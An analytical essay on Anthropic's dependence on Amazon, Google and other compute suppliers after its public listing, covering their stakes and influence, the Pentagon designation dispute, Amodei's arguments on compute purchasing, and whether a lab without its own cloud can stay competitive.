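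The same report estimates that the two clouds kept about $351 million of $2.16 billion in sales that year, or 16 cents of each dollar. Later figures are hard to reconcile with this. Lichtenberg cites a Bloomberg report that fees to these partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*, says that Anthropic pays such fees on nearly half of its sales, which would be about $8 billion for that half-year. The clouds would then have kept at least a third of this, so either their cut has roughly doubled or the $2.7 billion includes other payments.

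Amazon and Google also collect customer payments for Anthropic. At the end of 2025, they were collecting 60% of the $909 million that customers owed it. A dispute with either company could delay Anthropic's cash even if every customer paid on time. The arrangement also lets Amazon and Google see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms, which is useful to them because they sell rival models.

Anthropic has its own contracts with these customers, so it wouldn't automatically lose them if it could no longer sell through a cloud. But it would have to persuade each one to set up a separate account, and some buy through a cloud to avoid doing that.

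### Votes and other kinds of influence

After the listing, Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic and Google owned 13.4%, all in non-voting Class N shares. Google's stake is below its 14.99% cap, but Amazon's appears to exceed its 12% cap, and neither Lichtenberg nor Cape Fear Advisors explains why. Amazon's stake would be within the cap if the percentage were calculated from about 16.1 billion shares, including some not yet issued, instead of the 13.2 billion outstanding.

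Each investor can waive its own cap, so the caps are weak protection for Anthropic. The investors' lack of voting rights protects the company more. If Amazon converted all its notes, it would own 23.6% of Anthropic but still could not vote for directors.

Anthropic's seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the general shareholder vote through a single special share, and ordinary Class A shares carry the other 49.9%. That vote elects three of the seven directors. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects the other four. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Class N shares generally become voting shares when sold to an unaffiliated buyer. Buyers of Amazon's and Google's Class N shares could therefore gain votes, but not enough to outvote the founders.

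A supplier can influence Anthropic without holding votes, by deciding which customers get new chips first, how hard its sales staff promote Claude and whether to defer a payment. Anthropic warns investors that the cloud providers may put their own needs first, or those of competitors they have invested in. Zinner points out that the suppliers' contractual rights are not evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

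In January 2025, staff of the US Federal Trade Commission published a study of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic and Microsoft's with OpenAI. They found that the partnerships gave the investors significant equity and certain rights to revenue, and required the AI developers to spend much of the investment on the investors' clouds. Some agreements also gave the investor rights to be consulted, or access to sensitive technical and business information. The staff warned that these terms could make it harder for the developers to switch clouds and for other developers to get compute. They did not conclude that any company had broken the law.

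The UK's Competition and Markets Authority examined both Anthropic partnerships in 2024 but did not open a full merger investigation into either. In September, it found that the Amazon partnership fell below the thresholds for UK turnover and market share. In November, it decided that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. Both decisions came before the much larger deals of 2026. Lina Khan, who opened the American inquiry as chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said at the time of the listing that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

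### The Pentagon dispute

Governments can also put pressure on suppliers. In early 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions.

The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, first announced that no company doing business with the military could do any commercial business with Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the Pentagon. If the government had enforced this literally, each would have had to choose between the military and Anthropic, and Anthropic could have lost most of its compute. Buying from several clouds would have helped little, because the ban would have applied to all three, and to SpaceX.

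The formal designation was narrower and concerned the use of Claude in military contracts. In March, all three cloud providers said they would keep offering Claude for other work. In April, Amazon signed a much larger compute agreement with Anthropic. The damage was mainly to sales. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that more than 100 businesses had contacted Anthropic with doubts about continuing to work with it.

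The legal position is unsettled. In August, a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but in September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation 2–1. That ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Neither court decided whether the government could order cloud providers to stop serving Anthropic altogether. The contracts that Rijo lists among the S-1's exhibits cover a chip lease and supplier financing but not cloud hosting, so outsiders can't tell whether a cloud provider could suspend service under government pressure.

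### What the suppliers could lose

Amazon has strong financial reasons to support Anthropic. In September, its $238.7 billion stake in Anthropic consisted of $146.2 billion in notes and $92.5 billion in preferred stock. That total is more than twice the minimum Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon over ten years. If Amazon cut off Anthropic's compute, it could lose more from the fall in the value of its stake than from the lost compute revenue.

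Anthropic also accounts for a large share of the cloud providers' backlogs, the contracted sales they have yet to deliver. Its minimum commitment equals about 19% of AWS's $578 billion backlog. In May, Digitimes cited an estimate by The Information that Anthropic and OpenAI together accounted for roughly half of the big cloud providers' combined backlog of nearly $2 trillion. If either lab failed, the providers could be left with data centres they had built for customers who no longer needed them.

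The big clouds depend on Anthropic much less when measured against current sales. Cape Fear Advisors compared the average yearly value of each contract with the supplier's total revenue. Anthropic's commitment came to 1.5% for Amazon, 2.1% for Microsoft and 4.1% for Google's parent company, Alphabet, but 39% for Broadcom and 63% for SpaceX. Losing Anthropic's payments would change Amazon little, while Anthropic would struggle to train its next model without Amazon. Amazon's stake in Anthropic makes a complete cut-off unlikely, but it gives Amazon much less reason not to put its own models first when chips are scarce, since a delay of a few weeks at Anthropic would probably barely affect the share price.

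## Whether a standalone lab can stay competitive

Google can train its Gemini models in its own data centres, on chips it designs, and can pay for this with advertising revenue. Anthropic rents most of its machines and relies on sales of Claude and investors' money. Whether it can keep up depends partly on what "competitive" means. A lab is competitive on quality if its best model is about as good as its rivals' best, and on cost per task if customers pay no more for the same work. It also has to be able to pay its suppliers in bad years as well as good ones. A lab with an excellent model could still charge twice as much as Google or go bankrupt.

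### What Amodei has said

In July 2025, the journalist Alex Kantrowitz asked Amodei on the Big Technology Podcast how Anthropic, which had raised a little under $20 billion, could compete with companies worth trillions. Amodei pointed to capital efficiency. If Anthropic could do for $100 million what others did for $1 billion, he said, investors would get ten times as much for their money. He attributed this efficiency to the company's "talent density", its concentration of very able staff. He said that its data centres with Amazon were not growing substantially more slowly than anyone else's.

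Selling to businesses was part of his case. If a model improves from undergraduate to graduate level in biochemistry, he said, perhaps 1% of consumers care, but a company like Pfizer might pay ten times as much.

Amodei also argued that Anthropic's losses were misleading. In August 2025 he explained why to John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, in Cheeky Pint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on designing AGI-pilled products*. His example used invented numbers, which Dubach, in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*, sets out:

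| Year | Revenue from the previous year's model | Cost of training the next model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | – | $100m | –$100m |
| 2024 | $200m | $1bn | –$800m |
| 2025 | $2bn | $10bn | –$8bn |

In one example, each model earns twice what it cost to train, but the company's losses grow because each new model costs ten times as much to train as the last. The example leaves out the cost of running the models.

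By December 2025, Amodei's main concern was timing. At the *New York Times* DealBook Summit on December 3, he said he didn't know whether Anthropic's revenue would reach $20 billion or $50 billion in 2026. But data centres take a year or two to build, so Anthropic already had to decide how much compute to buy for 2027. It would lose customers if it bought too little and could go bankrupt if it bought too much. According to Sources' *Anthropic's AI bubble 'YOLO' warning*, the company wanted to be safe "even in the 10th percentile scenario", meaning in all but the worst tenth of the outcomes it foresaw.

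On February 13, 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Dario Amodei why Anthropic wasn't buying far more compute if he expected AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a data center" within a few years. Amodei answered that a lab could plan for $1 trillion of revenue, buy compute to match, and go bankrupt if it earned only $800 billion (Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*). Fortune (2026) described Anthropic's plans at the time as more cautious than those of the big cloud companies.

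In July 2025 Amodei said that $20 billion could compete with $100 billion, but by February 2026 he said Anthropic was buying compute on a scale "comparable to what the biggest players in the game are buying". He also gave a new explanation of profit. He imagined a lab that makes $50 billion a year by spending $100 billion on compute, half for research and half for serving customers who pay $150 billion. If demand is lower than expected, more of the compute goes to research and the lab loses money; if demand is higher, the lab profits but has less compute for research. Profit in a given year would then mostly reflect an error in forecasting demand. He said that Anthropic might be profitable in 2026, although it had told investors to expect profits from 2028.

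He expected the industry to settle at "three, maybe four" companies, as cloud computing has, because entry requires so much money and skill. He didn't claim in these interviews that any lab without its own cloud can compete, and the comparison with cloud computing doesn't obviously favour a lab that rents from the cloud companies.

The wider claim that a standalone lab can stay competitive depends on four assumptions: rivals will sell the lab enough compute, the lab can use that compute efficiently enough to offset the suppliers' profit margin, its revenue will grow fast enough to cover its commitments, and suppliers gain more by selling compute than by favouring their own models.

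### Whether rivals will sell enough compute

Amodei told Patel that the industry was building perhaps 10 to 15 GW in 2026 and that this would roughly triple each year, to about 100 GW in 2028 and 300 GW in 2029. A lab that wanted a tenth of all new capacity would need about 10 GW in 2028 and another 30 GW in 2029. In September, The Information counted Anthropic deals totaling only 14.8 GW, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects Anthropic to need more. If Amodei's forecast is right, Anthropic will need its rivals to agree to sell it increasing amounts of capacity every year.

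A signed contract also doesn't guarantee a working data centre, as Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the market data company PitchBook, tells Lauricella in *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*. Rolfes thinks Anthropic's range of suppliers gives it more room for error than a smaller lab has, though that room is limited.

The best evidence for this premise is Anthropic's deal with SpaceX, which owns the rival AI developer xAI. Even a direct competitor will sell computing capacity at the right price, although it is hard to plan research around capacity that a lab can lose on 90 days' notice.

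### Whether efficiency can offset the supplier's margin

If a cloud provider keeps a third of the rent as profit, Anthropic pays 1.5 times what the machine costs its owner. It then has to get 50% more work out of the machine to match the cost per unit of work of a rival that owns the same one. That is a plausible target. Amodei told Kantrowitz that Anthropic often found improvements that made its models 50% more efficient to run, and a Fortune profile reports the company's view that it trains and runs models more efficiently than others do.

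But Google can find the same improvements and still pay less for its machines. Patel similarly said that few technologies seem to spread as fast as better AI algorithms. Anthropic would have to stay ahead indefinitely to offset a permanent cost disadvantage.

While customers are queuing for TPUs, Google can't rent out the chips it uses for Gemini, so Gemini costs it the rent they would have earned, including the profit. Integration still makes Google safer, because it can give up that rent for years without running out of cash, while Anthropic has to pay its compute bills.

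Google charges less than Anthropic for at least some work. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, reported in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026) that Gemini 4 Neon performed about as well as Claude Fable 5.2 as a coding agent, at about half the cost per task. That cost is what the customer pays. Google's own costs may be lower because its machines are cheaper or its model is more efficient, or it may be accepting less profit.

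Suppliers' margins explain little of the gap. According to Downing, less than a third of the $8.9 billion that Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026, or under $3 billion, went to serving customers. Revenue in the second quarter alone was $11.6 billion, so serving cost less than 26 cents per dollar of revenue. If suppliers kept a third of that as profit, they earned less than 9 cents of each dollar that customers paid.

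Anthropic could therefore cut its prices a lot and still cover the cost of serving customers. That would leave less money for research, which uses most of its compute, and Anthropic pays the suppliers' margin on that compute too. On these figures, renting hurts Anthropic's research budget more than its ability to compete on price.

The split also supports part of Amodei's argument about losses, since Claude earns more than it costs to run. It doesn't show whether each model has earned back its training cost, because the research figure isn't broken down by model.

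### Whether revenue will grow fast enough

Amodei told Patel that it was hard to see how AI revenue could fail to reach trillions of dollars before 2030. Anthropic's own revenue has so far beaten his expectations, reaching an annualized $67.8 billion in the third quarter, well above the $50 billion he had given as a high outcome in December. Because it had underestimated demand, Anthropic bought billions of dollars of expensive short-term compute and made an operating loss. In Amodei's model, a company that underestimates demand squeezes its research and makes a profit.

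Growth has slowed since. Revenue rose 46% from the second quarter to the third, a pace that would multiply it by about 4.6 over a year, compared with ten in each of the previous three years. Amodei seems to have been right to be cautious when he warned Patel that a lab would go bankrupt if it bought compute for tenfold growth and got fivefold.

Dubach questions whether the growth can last. Amodei's example assumes every model earns twice its training cost, even when training costs $10 billion. If an open model, which anyone can download and run, is nearly as good six months later, Anthropic may not have time to earn the money back. Rolfes adds that Nvidia can offer open models cheaply because its main aim is to sell chips. Axios reported in June that some companies were already looking for cheaper models, which could turn Anthropic's focus on businesses into a weakness.

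Amodei replies that models differ more than clouds do, and that business customers are less fickle than consumers. Slower growth in the third quarter casts some doubt on the second claim. Mowshowitz connects the slowdown with a "rough patch" in how Claude compared with its rivals, though he also mentions claims of a seasonal dip. If the rough patch was the cause, a few months of weaker models were enough to affect sales.

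Anthropic's existing commitments don't require extraordinary growth. Its revenue would have to rise about 55% from its third-quarter pace to match their yearly average through 2030, and it grew almost that much in one quarter. Anthropic would need still more revenue to make a profit because it has other large costs. Keeping up with Google is harder because Anthropic would have to sign new and larger commitments before anyone knows whether the last ones paid off.

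### Whether suppliers gain more by selling

Amodei didn't defend this premise in the interviews above. Rolfes comes closer to defending it when he describes the cloud companies as financing a customer that then pays them. The premise looks sound for Amazon, which had none of the top three models in Artificial Analysis's November ranking. If Amazon withheld chips from Anthropic, many of Claude's customers would probably go to OpenAI or Google.

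Google has more to gain from favouring its own models. Suppose a customer would bring $100 of profit to whichever company won it. If Claude takes that customer from Gemini, Google's 13.4% stake in Anthropic gives it a claim on about $13. Google would be better off than if Gemini had kept the customer only if it also made more than $87 on the compute Anthropic rents to serve them, which seems unlikely. But Google can't assume that a customer who leaves Claude will choose Gemini. If only half did, withholding chips would earn Google an average of $50 per customer, but it would lose the $13 and the profit on the rented compute.

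That calculation is based on AI being an ordinary business. If Google came to believe that the next model would decide who led the industry for years, a few billion dollars of rent would matter much less to it. Amodei's forecasts, if correct, make this more likely, because a supplier has more reason to keep its chips when AI advances faster.

### What a lead in the rankings is worth

Anthropic's models were competitive on quality in late 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, scored a record 174 on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. That was five points above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra above Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Anthropic and OpenAI both rent most of their compute, so a lab does not need to own a cloud to build the best model.

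It's much less clear how long such a lead lasts. Epoch AI reported on November 17 that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2, eight days after its release. The best score on Epoch's index had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a five-point lead equals about four months of progress. In late October, another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, took first place in Artificial Analysis's ranking while it was available only to selected users.

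Rankings also reflect past spending. A model released in November 2026 ran on data centres ordered a year or two earlier, so today's spending will affect the models of 2027 and 2028. *Fortune* reported in October that Alphabet planned up to $205 billion of capital spending for 2026 and Amazon about $220 billion. Anthropic's compute cost $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Even at its third-quarter pace of about $40 billion a year, it was spending about a fifth as much as Alphabet.

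That ratio exaggerates the gap. Alphabet's money buys equipment that lasts for years and also runs Search, YouTube and its cloud business, including machines that Anthropic will rent. Nobody outside Google knows how much goes to Gemini. Still, Axios wrote in June that Anthropic's lead "could be fleeting", particularly because Google planned to raise another $80 billion. Google can also withstand falling behind for a year, but Anthropic may not be able to because it has no other business. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in "closing the loop", which means using AI to improve AI.

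### Anthropic's own data centres and chips

Anthropic has started to rely less on cloud providers. Forlini reports that under the Anthropic Direct programme, partners find the land and power and manage the buildings, and Anthropic leases the compute inside. Its rent is $125.2 billion over five years, before interest, or about $25 billion a year. Amodei told Patel that a gigawatt costs roughly $10 billion to $15 billion a year, so that rent might pay for about 2 GW.

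His estimate is consistent with the price of a smaller deal. Forkast reports that Anthropic will pay $10 billion over six years for 133 MW of Nvidia capacity in Norway, or about $12.5 billion a year per gigawatt.

Chip leases work in a similar way. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a deal where the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone arrange about $36 billion of debt for a company that exists only to buy TPUs and lease them to Anthropic. Anthropic gets the chips without paying for them up front or renting them from Google Cloud, but it has to find a building for them and keep them in use. Building leases can commit it for much longer than chip leases. Cape Fear Advisors found a 20-year lease on about 401 MW at a site in Kentucky, which is four times as long as a five-year chip lease.

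The S-1 says that Direct should account for a growing share of compute investment and bring "long-term economic advantages". Anthropic therefore seems to see these leases as more than a stopgap until chips become plentiful, and to accept that renting everything from the clouds costs too much in the long run. This supports the case for controlling data centres but not for owning every stage, because Anthropic still leaves the land, the power and much of the financing to others, and many of the leased chips are Google's design.

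Anthropic's plan for its own chip goes further towards integration, but it is at an early stage. In July, Constantin reported that the company hadn't committed to a design (*Anthropic is in talks with Samsung to manufacture a custom AI chip*, 2026). By August it was building a design team, which Wang presents as a response to the shortage of processors (*Anthropic builds in-house chip design team*, 2026). Liu expects the chip to aim for cheaper inference rather than the highest performance (*Anthropic's reported chip plans with Samsung could ease inference costs*, 2026).

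Such a chip might save less than its name suggests, because serving customers takes less than a third of Anthropic's compute spending. Halving that cost would cut the total by less than a sixth. The saving could be larger if Anthropic could also use the chip to generate the responses needed for reinforcement learning. Anthropic would still need a manufacturer, high-bandwidth memory, and data center space with enough power.
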